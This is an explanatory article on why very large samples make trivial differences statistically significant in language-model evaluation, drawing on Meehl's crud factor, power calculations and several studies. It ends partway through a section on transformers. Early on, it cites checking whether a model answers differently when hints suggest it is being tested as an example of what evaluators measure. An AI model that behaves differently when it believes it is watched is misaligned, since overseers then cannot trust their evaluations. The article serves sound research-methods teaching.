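# Statistically significant but trivial effects in AI evaluation with very large samples

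## How more samples make a small difference statistically significant

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large, but it may still be too small to matter. In small samples, only a fairly large difference can stand out from the noise, but in very large samples, a test also detects differences that nobody would act on. The psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken found this problem in large psychological datasets, where nearly every variable correlated with every other. It now also occurs in research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of thousands of times at little cost.

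Much of that research is evaluation, which means running a model on chosen questions or tasks to measure how it behaves. An evaluator may want to know whether a model refuses harmful requests less often in one language than in another, or whether it answers differently when the prompt contains hints that it is being tested. Evaluators usually use a significance test to compare the model's behaviour under the two conditions.

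### One question in two wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Should a small town spend its surplus on a new library? Answer yes or no." She then asks again, changing the ending to "Please answer yes or no." A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a yes one time and a no the next. Each sampled response is called a draw. An item is one prompt, question or scenario in an evaluation, and a researcher can take any number of draws from it. Here the library question is the only item, and the two wordings are the conditions. Say she takes 10,000 draws with each wording, and the model answers yes 50% of the time without "please" and 51% of the time with it.

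Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, formalize the comparison with a question about whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, written with and without the dots in his initials. They write p₁ and p₂ for the model's true probabilities of answering yes to the two wordings, and treat repeated queries as independent draws. They test the hypothesis that p₁ = p₂. This is the exact-zero null, the hypothesis that two conditions do not differ at all, which researchers try to reject with the usual significance test.

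The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the exact-zero null were true. For a difference of one percentage point with 10,000 draws per wording, the p-value is about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one experiment out of six. Before looking at the data, the researcher picks a significance level, conventionally 5%, and calls the result significant if the p-value falls below it. So when the null is true, she will report a difference that does not exist in 5% of experiments. This error is called a false positive or type I error.

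She can also miss a difference that does exist. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* (Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) describes how they choose a significance level, the power they want and the smallest difference worth finding, then calculate the sample size they need. With 1,000 draws per wording, the library experiment has more than 99% power to detect a ten-point difference and about 7% power to detect a one-point difference.

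None of these quantities measures how big the difference is. For that, the researcher needs an effect size, which expresses the size of a difference or association in percentage points, as a correlation, or in standard deviations. The observed effect size in the library example is one percentage point. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in that estimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that the method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true value in roughly 95% of repeated experiments. In the library example, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. It contains zero, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

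### Why trials on a model are cheap

A psychologist who wanted 10,000 answers to each of two wordings would have to recruit about 20,000 people. Asking the same person repeatedly is no substitute, because people remember their earlier answers.

Researchers can sample a language model as many times as their budget allows, because the model is a file of numbers that can be copied onto many machines. After each answer, the software can discard the conversation and start the next trial from exactly the same state, so nothing carries over unless the researcher puts it in the prompt. Lin (2025) calls these trials "stateless completions" in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Lin grants that they may count as independent draws from one model's distribution of outputs, though they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.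 Acharyya and colleagues took about 20 million draws from a small open model for about $200. Taking more draws per item does not increase the number of different items.

### From too little power to too much

For most of its history, psychology had the opposite problem, with samples too small to detect many real effects. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, examined 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Their *Correction* (2021) puts the median power at 0.12 for small effects, 0.46 for medium and 0.78 for large. Power had not improved in half a century, because samples had stayed small. Vankelecom and colleagues cite a separate survey of 200 meta-analyses, covering nearly 8,000 papers, which found that median power was slightly above 36% and that only 8% of the studies had adequate power.

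Low power makes researchers miss real effects and overestimate the ones they detect. With only 100 draws per wording of the library question, random error is so large that only an observed gap of about 14 points or more counts as significant. If "please" really raises the share of yes answers by five points, the researcher will see a gap that large in the right direction about one time in ten, and she will then report an effect nearly three times its true size. If journals print only significant results, the printed effects are too large on average. Vankelecom and colleagues describe this bias, commonly called the winner's curse.

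Replication projects have found effects shrinking in this way. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team retested 274 published claims from 164 papers, mostly with ample power to detect the original effect. About half of the papers replicated by the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction, and the median effect size, as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples are one popular explanation, along with unreported negative results and questionable research practices. Still, a generation of psychologists reasonably concluded that more data is better.

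Experiments on models can easily follow that advice. With 100,000 draws per wording, the library experiment has over 99% power to detect a one-point difference, and any observed gap above 0.44 points is significant. The winner's curse nearly disappears, because almost every experiment detects the difference and the estimates fall close to the true value. But researchers can now infer very little about the size of a difference from its significance. With 100 draws per wording, significance required an observed gap of about 14 points, even if that estimate was inflated, whereas with 100,000 a gap of half a point is enough.

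Other fields faced this problem before AI research did. In information systems research, the internet had made samples of well over 10,000 observations common. *Too Big to Fail* (2013), a commentary by Mingfeng Lin, Henry Lucas and Galit Shmueli, surveyed papers in that field and found that many supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient, which shows whether the estimated relationship is positive or negative.

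### The square root of the number of draws

The arithmetic behind this is short. Score each draw 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model's true probability of a yes is p, the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n independent draws is p(1 − p)/n. The two wordings have separate draws, so the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one. Writing p̂₁ and p̂₂ for the observed shares of yes answers, the test statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error:

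z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √[ p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n ]

Both terms under the root contain the same n, which can come out in front:

z = √n × (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √[ p̂₁(1 − p̂₁) + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂) ]

If the exact-zero null is true, z follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It then exceeds 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, which is why 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. If the null is false by any amount, more draws bring the fraction to the right of √n closer to a nonzero constant that depends only on p₁ and p₂. Because √n keeps growing, z grows too, and a hundred times as many draws makes it about ten times as large.

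For an observed difference of exactly one point, 50% against 51%, the formula gives:

| Draws per wording | Standard error (points) | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.07 | 0.14 | 0.89 | −12.9 to 14.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.16 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 4.47 | 0.000008 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 14.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.86 to 1.14 |

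The effect size is one point in every row, but the researcher knows it more precisely as the sample grows. The p-value in the last row is overwhelming evidence only that the difference is not zero. The confidence interval in the same row is far easier to interpret, because it puts the true difference at about one point, give or take a seventh of a point.

The same formula gives the number of draws an experiment needs. From one repetition of the experiment to the next, z varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. For 80% of repetitions to land above 1.96, the expected value has to sit 0.84 higher, at 2.80. Setting z to 2.80 and solving for n gives

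n = 2.80² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The difference enters as a square, so a difference one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many draws. From a base rate of 50%, for 80% power at the 5% level:

| True difference | Draws needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 385 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

Most of the sample sizes in this table are not feasible in a study of people. This limit crudely filters out trivial effects, because nobody can detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. With a small model, every sample size in the table is feasible. Twenty million draws, split evenly between two wordings, would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.06 percentage points.

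The sample needed to detect a difference also depends on the base rate. The variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end, so a difference of a given size is easier to detect when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes only about 2,300 draws per condition, against 39,200 for the same one-point gap at 50%. Low variance has a similar effect when researchers use models to stand in for human respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that models often give less varied answers than people do, which can inflate statistical power while the findings lose practical significance. With a model's small variance, a standard power formula gives a sample size that is a fraction of what a study of people would need.

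The argument also applies to measurements other than yes-or-no answers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the general case in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015). For a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual test statistic equals √n × μ/σ plus a random term that does not grow with n. Unless μ is exactly zero, the statistic tends to plus or minus infinity as n grows, and the p-value shrinks exponentially. The same is true of regression coefficients and anything else that researchers can estimate ever more accurately by collecting more data. In the library example, once the counts are large, every additional 23,000 draws per wording divides the p-value by about ten.

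Shalizi repeats a saying he credits to the statistician Andrew Gelman, that "the p-value is a measure of sample size". More precisely, he says, a p-value combines the size of the effect, how precisely each observation measures it, and the number of observations. A reader who sees only the p-value cannot separate the three. He suggests that "statistically detectable" would have been a better term than "statistically significant", and he advises reporting a confidence interval with every p-value. A small p-value can come from a parameter that is tiny but almost certainly not zero, or from one that might be nearly any size and whose interval only just excludes zero, and the confidence interval distinguishes these cases.

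### A regression on 23,952 words

A 2025 study by Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen shows this pattern. They asked why language models do worse in some languages than in others. One possible cause was the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, so they scored how often a tokenizer's cuts fell on the boundary between a word's stem and its ending. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to test whether they could predict the score from a word's length, the number of pieces it was cut into and the type of language it came from.

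The regression had one observation for each of 23,952 words. Word length and number of pieces were both significant, with p below 0.001, but the adjusted R-squared was 0.021, so all the predictors together accounted for about 2% of the variation in the scores. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) re-examined the study and attributed the p-values to the sample size. The statistic that tests a regression coefficient is proportional to √n, as z is in the comparison of two wordings.

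A rough calculation supports them. The published test statistics correspond to z values of about 7.8 for the number of pieces and 19.1 for word length. With the same underlying relationships but a hundredth of the words (about 240), both z values would be about a tenth as large, at 0.8 and 1.9. Neither would reach the 1.96 needed for significance, so the table would show no significant predictors, although the 2% would be about the same.

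Arnett and Bergen themselves called the effects "extremely small" and concluded that such weak predictors could not explain a gap of more than 20% between the scores of two families of languages. Poelman and colleagues also object to that inference, because a low R-squared in a linear regression shows only that a straight line fits badly, and the variables can still be strongly related. Their example takes 20,000 random numbers between −0.96 and 1.04 and squares each of them. The original numbers completely determine the squares, yet a linear regression of one on the other gives an adjusted R-squared of 0.021, with p again below 0.001. An effect size can therefore be misleading if the model used to calculate it doesn't suit the data. The comparison of two wordings avoids this problem because a difference in percentage points needs no assumption about the shape of a curve.

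The same re-examination found that the analysis scripts for another of the tests had entered every measurement three times. Copying each measurement k times leaves the averages unchanged but multiplies the test statistic by about √k, so this one came out about 1.7 times too large. Removing the duplicates fixes that mistake. Fresh draws from a model, however, are legitimate data, and the z value they produce is correct, but it is an error to read that value as a measure of importance.

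### Why a stricter threshold does not help

The one-point difference in the example is real, so detecting it is not a false positive. A second researcher who repeated the experiment with a million draws per wording would find it again. A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists, and extra draws do not make those more common. If "please" had no effect on the library question, 5% of experiments would come out significant with either 100 or a million draws per wording.

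Multiple testing is a separate problem, though easily collected data makes it worse too. A researcher who runs more tests has more chances of getting a false positive. Poelman and colleagues count 14 tests behind Arnett and Bergen's three main hypotheses. If no real difference existed anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 51%. Lin warns that it is easy to run many tests in experiments on models, since a researcher can try different prompts, settings and scoring methods in an afternoon. Announcing the analysis in advance reduces the problem, as does a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

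These remedies work because chance results rarely have very small p-values, but a small real difference has a very small p-value when it is measured with a great many draws. For 14 tests, Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036. The weaker of the two results in the word regression has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it is still significant after the correction.

In *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing*, Sorrenti and Miranskyy (2026) trained models to label the parts of web server logs and tested whether the length of text that one type of model could take in affected its error rate. They compared three lengths in pairs, with roughly 935,000 scored predictions at each length. Every comparison stayed statistically significant after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the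 significant results. But every effect size was below 0.1, which they count as negligible, and the median error was the same at all three lengths. They concluded that length made little practical difference.

They could draw that conclusion because they had reported an effect size alongside the p-value. For the test they used, effect size is usually defined as z divided by the square root of the number of observations, which cancels z's growth with sample size. With 935,000 pairs of observations, an effect size of 0.01, a tenth of their cut-off for "negligible", gives a z of nearly 10.

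A researcher can set a stricter significance level, but a modest increase in sample size is enough to meet it. Suppose she plans a million tests on her model and applies Bonferroni's correction, so that a result must reach a p-value of 0.00000005. To detect the same one-point difference with 80% power, she now needs about 198,000 draws per wording instead of 39,200, about five times as many.

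## The crud factor: Meehl's argument and the evidence from psychology

If most of the differences that researchers look for were exactly zero, very large samples would do little harm, because larger samples do not produce more false positives. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued for more than twenty years that hardly any of these differences are zero in "soft" psychology, by which he chiefly meant the clinical, counselling, personality and social branches. Researchers in these fields mostly observe people without intervening and look for correlations or for differences between groups. Meehl said that everything in these fields correlates to some extent with everything else. He used the term "crud factor" for these real associations between almost any two variables, which exist whatever theory a researcher is testing.

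Others had noticed the pattern before him. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology on the subject, includes a 1938 paper by Joseph Berkson on tests of whether measurements follow the bell curve. No real measurements follow it perfectly, so with about 200,000 of them the test will always find a significant departure. If everyone knows the result in advance, Berkson wrote, "it is no test at all". In 1960 Jum Nunnally described a public opinion study of 700 people in which nearly all the correlations were significant, including some that made little sense. David Bakan reported in 1966 that he had divided about 60,000 people by arbitrary criteria, such as whether they lived east or west of the Mississippi, or in Maine or elsewhere, and compared their scores on a battery of tests, and that every comparison was significant. Meehl and his Minnesota colleague David Lykken explained why this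 happens and how it affects the testing of theories.

### Why exact equality is unlikely

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, described how a child's speed at naming colours could be related to the father's religion, though the two seem unconnected. Religious denomination is correlated with social class, which affects how much a child wants to do well at a school-like task. Class is also correlated with general intelligence, which is correlated with vocabulary, including words for colours. Meehl also thought that a child from a church with a colourful liturgy might pay slightly more attention to colour. Each of these links is weak and some may not exist, but the two variables would be completely unrelated only if every link were zero or the links happened to cancel.

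Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, put the same argument as an equation. A person's score on any trait depends on a long list of causes in the genes and the life history. If the causes simply add up, which Meehl assumed for convenience, the average score of a group is

ȳ = b₁x̄₁ + b₂x̄₂ + … + bₖx̄ₖ

Here x̄₁ is the group's average on the first cause, b₁ is the weight of that cause, and so on. Men and women each have their own equation. For the two equations to give the same average, either every weight and every x̄ must be the same for both sexes, or the differences must cancel exactly. Meehl thought nobody could seriously believe in such a coincidence.

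Sampling error does not produce the crud factor. *Everything Is Correlated* includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations of each. Only about 0.2% of the correlations between them were above .10 or below −.10. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship, and its square is the share of variation that two variables have in common.) If a large dataset contains many correlations above .10, something other than chance must be producing them.

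By this argument, a psychologist knows before collecting any data that the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is false. Meehl (1978) pointed out in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that whether a study rejects it depends on the design, the quality of the measurements and, above all, the number of people studied, not on whether the researcher's theory is true.

### Minnesota school seniors and other large samples

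In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave 57,000 high school seniors a questionnaire about their families, plans, attitudes to school and leisure activities. Meehl and Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables, including birth order, religious preference and father's occupation, and all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. When they counted each leisure activity and school organization as a separate variable, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% (about 910) were significant. If all the variables had been unrelated, about 50 pairs would have been significant. The median variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44.

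Some of the relationships are easy to explain and others are baffling. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Among Lutherans, 67% of those in the Missouri Synod played an instrument or sang, compared with 58% in another branch. About 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. Meehl insisted that these were real differences in Minnesota, not false positives, and they were stable because the sample included 57,000 students.

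The survey has limits as evidence. Meehl and Lykken never published it as a study, and Meehl offered it as an amusing illustration of a point he considered obvious. With 57,000 people, even a correlation of about .008 is significant, so the count of significant pairs doesn't measure how large the relationships are. In an early report of the same data in 1967, Meehl wrote that 91% of the pairs were significant and that the exceptions were concentrated among a few variables that were unreliable or lumped unlike categories together. Poor measurement may therefore explain many of the exceptions.

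A second example comes from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 550 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. The Mayo Clinic had given it to about 25,000 men and 25,000 women, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items, or 92%. These included "I like poetry", "I sometimes tease animals" and "I think Lincoln was greater than Washington". With samples of that size, a gap of 0.9 percentage points is always significant. But the gaps Meehl lists range from a few points to more than 30, so many of them would have been significant in much smaller studies.

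### How often a worthless theory succeeds

Theories in soft psychology predict that one group will score higher than another, or that two traits will correlate, but they seldom predict how large the effect will be. Researchers test the null hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, and count the result as support for the theory if they reject the null and the effect has the predicted sign. In 1967 Meehl asked how often this procedure would support a theory with no truth in it.

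Meehl imagined two urns, one containing every possible theory in some area of psychology and the other every possible experiment. A researcher draws one of each at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the first group than in the second. The true difference is almost never zero, so it is positive in about half of the experiments and negative in the rest. If the sample is large enough to detect any difference, the prediction succeeds about half the time. He compared this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

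Waller (2004), in *The fallacy of the null hypothesis in soft psychology*, carried out something close to this thought experiment. He had the MMPI answers of 81,485 people, and for each of 511 items he predicted at random whether men or women would score higher. Of these predictions, 46% were statistically significant in the chosen direction. He then ran another 320,922 tests, dividing people by their answers to one item at a time instead of by sex and randomly predicting which group would score higher on each of the other items. On average, 47% of these predictions succeeded. This is about what one would expect from the Mayo Clinic data, because if 92% of items really separate two groups, random predictions will pick the right direction for half of those, or 46% of all items.

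Meehl's 1990 paper shows that the problem does not require tens of thousands of people. Suppose the average correlation between variables in some field is .30. A researcher picks two variables at random and splits people at the median of the first. If that variable follows a bell curve, people in the top half average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and those in the bottom half 0.8 below it, so the two groups are 1.6 standard deviations apart. On the second variable, they differ by .30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations.

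Meehl looked through several journals and took 37 people per group as typical. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.236 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.48 standard deviations is a little over 2 standard errors. A one-tailed test at the 5% level needs only 1.65. Allowing for sampling error, the researcher has a 64% chance of a significant difference, and because the predicted direction was arbitrary, the difference would match the prediction half the time. A theory with no connection to the facts therefore has about one chance in three of passing, six or seven times the 5% most researchers have in mind. With an average correlation of .40, its chance would be 43%.

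The same calculation for other sample sizes, with both smaller correlations and Meehl's own, gives the chance that a worthless theory passes:

| People per group | True correlation .02 | True correlation .10 | True correlation .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| 100 | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a small sample, the significance test offers some protection against a worthless theory as long as the crud is weak. In a very large sample, even a correlation of .02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variation, gives a worthless theory a 50% chance of a significant result in the direction it predicts.

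Half is probably too low for real research, because psychologists don't choose directions at random. Desirable traits tend to go together, and so do symptoms of mental illness. A researcher with a useless theory but ordinary common sense will usually predict that people who do well on one ability test do well on another, and the correct prediction will count as support for the theory. Meehl called this the "bubba factor", a name he borrowed from the psychologist Leon Festinger.

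Pilot studies push the success rate up further. When Meehl asked audiences of psychologists for a show of hands, nearly all said they ran a small version of a study before the main one. If the pilot difference went against the theory, they dropped the idea. Otherwise, they used the size of the difference to choose a sample large enough to make it significant. Where every difference is real, researchers who do this find the crud that agrees with their theory and then collect enough data to confirm it. In the limiting case, which Meehl called a nightmare, researchers always follow this routine and have unlimited money and time, so every theory comes out well supported even though none is true.

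A critic might object that nobody can list all possible theories and experiments, so the probability of drawing one from an urn has no clear meaning. Meehl replied that the 5% significance level has the same defect, because it describes how often researchers would err over an endless series of experiments in which the null is true, and nobody can list those either. He would not accept the objection from anyone who uses significance tests. The objection also does not apply to Waller's 46%, which is a count.

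### Meehl's paradox

More people, better instruments and tighter control all raise a study's power. In his 1967 paper, Meehl mainly argues that these improvements make it easier for a bad theory to pass its test in psychology but harder in physics.

The difference arises because a physical theory usually predicts a number, and the physicist tests whether the measured value departs from it. The theory serves as the null hypothesis, so a significant result counts against it. Suppose a worthless theory predicts a value picked at random between 0 and 100. If the measurement is accurate to within 10 units either way, the prediction has roughly a 20% chance of agreeing with it. With a hundred times as many observations, the measurement is accurate to within 1 unit and the chance falls to about 2%. For a worthless psychological theory in the middle column of the table, the same hundredfold increase,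 from 100 people per group to 10,000, raises the chance of success from 15% to 50%.

*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (Andrew Gelman, 2026) illustrates the physical case with planetary orbits. With enough observations, astronomers rejected Copernicus's circles and adopted Kepler's ellipses. More observations showed departures from the ellipses, which astronomers explained first with another planet and eventually with general relativity. They learned something from each failure, but in Gelman's view, a psychologist who rejects the hypothesis that two traits are unrelated has learned only that there is now enough data to estimate a bigger model.

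If a theory predicts the wrong direction, a large study will almost certainly show it, but passing this test is weak evidence for the theory. When a true theory always passes and a worthless one passes half the time, a pass doubles the odds in the theory's favour. Researchers who assume that the true effect is exactly zero when a theory is worthless expect such a theory to pass only 5% of the time, in which case a pass would multiply the odds by 20.

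Adding up many such results does not fix the method. If every null is false, the number of significant results mostly reflects how large the studies were, along with the quality of their measures and how well the researchers guessed the sign. Meehl's 1978 title refers to the asterisks that mark significant results in tables, and he complained about reviewers who count them and conclude that a theory is doing fairly well if seven studies out of ten support it.

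Meehl wanted theories that predict numbers, even rough ones, or failing that a range, a ranking or the shape of a curve. Gelman accepts Meehl's criticism and also sees no use in rejecting a hypothesis that nobody believed, but he disagrees with this solution. He doesn't believe psychology can produce models like those of physics, because too many things are going on in a person's head. He would rather have researchers build the best imperfect model they can and keep replacing it.

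### How large the crud is

Meehl's argument shows only that the correlations are not zero. He admitted in 1990 that neither he nor anyone else had accurate information about their average size, which varies by field. Published estimates differ by a factor of four.

In a 1968 paper that *Everything Is Correlated* quotes at length, Lykken guessed that two "unrelated" psychological variables share 4% to 5% of their variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about .20, or a difference of nearly half a standard deviation between two groups. He called this an "ambient noise level" and suggested that psychologists measure it in their own field, so that they could compare the correlation a theory predicts with the usual correlation between variables that no theory connects.

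Meehl's figures are higher. The MMPI has ten clinical scales, each for a different disorder or trait, which form 45 pairs. The correlations between paired scales are almost always positive, even though some of the disorders are close to opposites, and a typical correlation is between .35 and .40. For a well-known questionnaire about vocational interests, he found an average absolute correlation of about .40.

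At the low end, in aggression research, Ferguson and Heene (2021) took variables with little theoretical bearing on aggression from two large surveys and correlated them with delinquency and conduct problems. Some of the correlations approached or exceeded .10, and Ferguson and Heene advised researchers not to treat anything smaller than .10 as support for a hypothesis.

These estimates differ partly because they describe different kinds of pairs. Two scales from the same questionnaire share a format, and some people agree with statements or admit to problems more readily than others, which raises every correlation within the questionnaire. Meehl's figures include this effect, so they are a poor guide to the correlation between two variables picked from a general survey. Measurement error lowers observed correlations. Lykken's .20 assumes perfect measurement, while an observed correlation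 is roughly the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second). If both reliabilities are .50, which would not be unusual for single survey questions, a true correlation of .20 is observed as roughly .10.

Published correlations provide a little more evidence. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) found that even the nonsignificant correlations were larger on average than they would have been if the true values were all zero. This could be because of the crud factor, or because many of these studies had too few participants to detect real effects.

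The larger the crud correlations, the less data it takes to mistake one for a discovery. An observed correlation of .10 becomes significant with about 385 people, and one of .35 with about 32. If crud correlations are as large as Meehl thought, ordinary samples are enough to cause the problem, and enormous ones only make it worse.

### Too small to matter, or no evidence for the theory

Some psychologists answered Meehl that nobody would be misled by a tiny difference in a huge sample. He replied that crud is often not tiny. His reply distinguishes the complaint that an effect is too small to matter from one that people often confuse with it, that an effect of any size is no evidence for the theory that predicted it.

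William Hays's statistics textbook, which Meehl recommended, has an example of an effect too small to matter in practice. Two groups of 1,000 children learn to read by different methods, and their average test scores are 147.21 and 147.64. The difference is highly significant, with a z of nearly 3. Yet about 45% of the children taught by the better method score below the average of the other group. Someone guessing whether a child is above or below the overall average would be wrong 50% of the time without knowing the method and 49% of the time knowing it. If the children were randomly assigned to the groups, the method probably caused the difference, but a school would have little reason to pay for new textbooks.

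By contrast, Episcopalians in the Minnesota survey were more than twice as likely as Baptists, Lutherans or Methodists to plan to attend college in another state. A college recruiter could use that fact. But suppose a psychologist had predicted it from a theory that formal church services make children more independent of their parents. The successful prediction would have given the theory almost no support, because family income, where the churches are and where the parents went to college could all produce the same gap. Neither a larger gap nor data from another 57,000 students would help to choose between these explanations.

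Meehl directed his criticism at theories that try to explain something. He said that most of it did not apply to what he called technological generalizations, such as the claim that a certain response to an inkblot test predicts the risk of suicide. A clinician who wants a warning sign needs to know how well it predicts more than why it works. For that purpose, a correlation that is pure crud can be valuable if it is large and stable.

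The two complaints therefore need different remedies. Reporting effect sizes and setting a minimum size that counts will deal with trivial differences, but a strong correlation produced by social class would pass any such threshold. To learn whether a theory is right, a researcher needs a prediction that its rivals do not make, or an experiment that removes the rival causes. A small effect can also be very informative. General relativity accounts for an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree. This was strong evidence for the theory because the number could be derived from it but not from Newton's theory.

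### Crud as an excuse

Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, traced how psychologists have used the term "crud factor" since Meehl and found widespread confusion about it. In empirical papers, researchers often cite the crud factor to dismiss effects that are significant but very small. Orben and Lakens object that this makes it a convenient way to disregard unwanted results, although its existence ought to be a large inconvenience for the whole discipline. They also question whether anyone can prove that it exists or estimate its size.

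Orben and Lakens define the crud factor as the idea that, in correlational research, "all variables are connected through causal structures" that produce real non-zero correlations. *The regression trap* quotes this definition in a discussion of behaviour-change programmes. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, which examined 198 correlations between laboratory tasks and found a median of .13, describes the crud factor differently, as the idea that correlations between 0 and .20 are "nothing but noise", while noting that Orben and Lakens dispute it. Crud in Meehl's sense would still be there if researchers tested the entire population, so it is not noise. Lykken's phrase about ambient noise may have encouraged the misunderstanding.

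The confusion has practical consequences. A bigger sample would get rid of correlations that were only noise, but it measures crud more accurately. Meehl's work doesn't support a fixed cut-off at .20 either, since he thought that .35 was typical of some domains. A researcher who dismisses a rival's correlation of .08 as crud without measuring the crud in that field has no grounds for treating her own .12 differently. Lykken's Plimsoll mark would at least apply the same standard to both, but someone would first have to decide which variables count as unrelated, which is a large part of what Orben and Lakens say remains unclear.

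### The exemption for experiments

This argument applies to observational studies, in which researchers don't assign people to groups. In a true experiment, the researcher assigns people to conditions at random. Existing traits such as social class, intelligence and religion still affect the scores, but on average they affect both groups equally. In the equation for the group average, the x̄'s and the weights can then differ systematically only if the treatment changes them. If the treatment has no effect on the outcome by any route, the expected difference is exactly zero, without any improbable cancellation.

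For this reason Meehl stated in 1990 that the crud factor does not apply to pure experiments. But he counted a study as correlational if its important result is an interaction, meaning that the treatment affects some kinds of people more than others. His example was a study in which researchers make students anxious by telling them they have failed an exam, then test whether introverts respond differently from extraverts. Random assignment determines which students are told they failed, but introverts and extraverts differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the difference in their responses.

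Meehl wrote in a footnote that several of his best graduate students and Lykken thought the exemption too cautious. He said they made a strong case but did not persuade him. In his 1968 paper, Lykken had already classed the effect of a treatment as a special case of a correlation, and assumed that it too is never exactly zero.

Meehl had once been closer to this view himself. In 1967 he thought the argument was still strong for experiments, although he expected the differences to be much smaller on average. Almost anything a person notices can affect general states such as arousal, attention or anxiety, which in turn affect nearly every kind of performance. He cited findings that people remember a list of syllables better if there is a faint smell of peppermint both when they learn it and when they recall it, and that they solve problems slightly less well in a messy room. He was confident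 that with enough people and good measurements he would find a difference in colour naming between those who had just eaten and those who had gone ten hours without food, even though no interesting theory connects hunger with naming colours.

The psychologist William Oakes challenged this in 1975, in a paper excerpted in *Everything Is Correlated*. He agreed that the exact-zero null is generally false when people sort themselves into groups, but denied that it is generally false in experiments. His main example was a US government programme that gave 13,000 schoolchildren two hours a day of special teaching in reading and mathematics for a school year. Their progress did not differ significantly from that of 10,000 other children.

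If the 23,000 children counted as independent observations, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations would have been significant. They were not fully independent, because children in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so the study was less sensitive than its size suggests. A non-significant result also cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, and a sample of 23 million children might have revealed a difference. Still, Oakes's example shows that a year of extra teaching can have an effect too small for an unusually large study to detect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any large sample will produce a significant result.

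The disagreement matters little in practice for studies of people, because few experiments are large enough to detect effects as weak as those in dispute. Experiments on language models can be that large, and they usually have the form that Meehl exempted, because the researcher changes only the prompt. Even in 1967, when Meehl thought that nearly every manipulation had some effect, he made an exception for the most trivial ones, such as a very slight change in the word order of the instructions.

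## Why almost any change to a prompt changes a model's answers

Meehl exempted experiments from the crud factor because a treatment may have no effect. In an experiment on a model, the researcher writes both prompts, so nothing like social class can make the two conditions differ beforehand. If both conditions ran on the same set-up and the answers differ, the change to the prompt caused the difference. But it is hard to find a change with no effect, because every piece of the prompt enters the calculation that produces the answer, even an extra comma that a person might overlook in a questionnaire.

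The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position with a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The list at the final position after the last layer is the prompt's internal state, and it determines the probability of every possible next token. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

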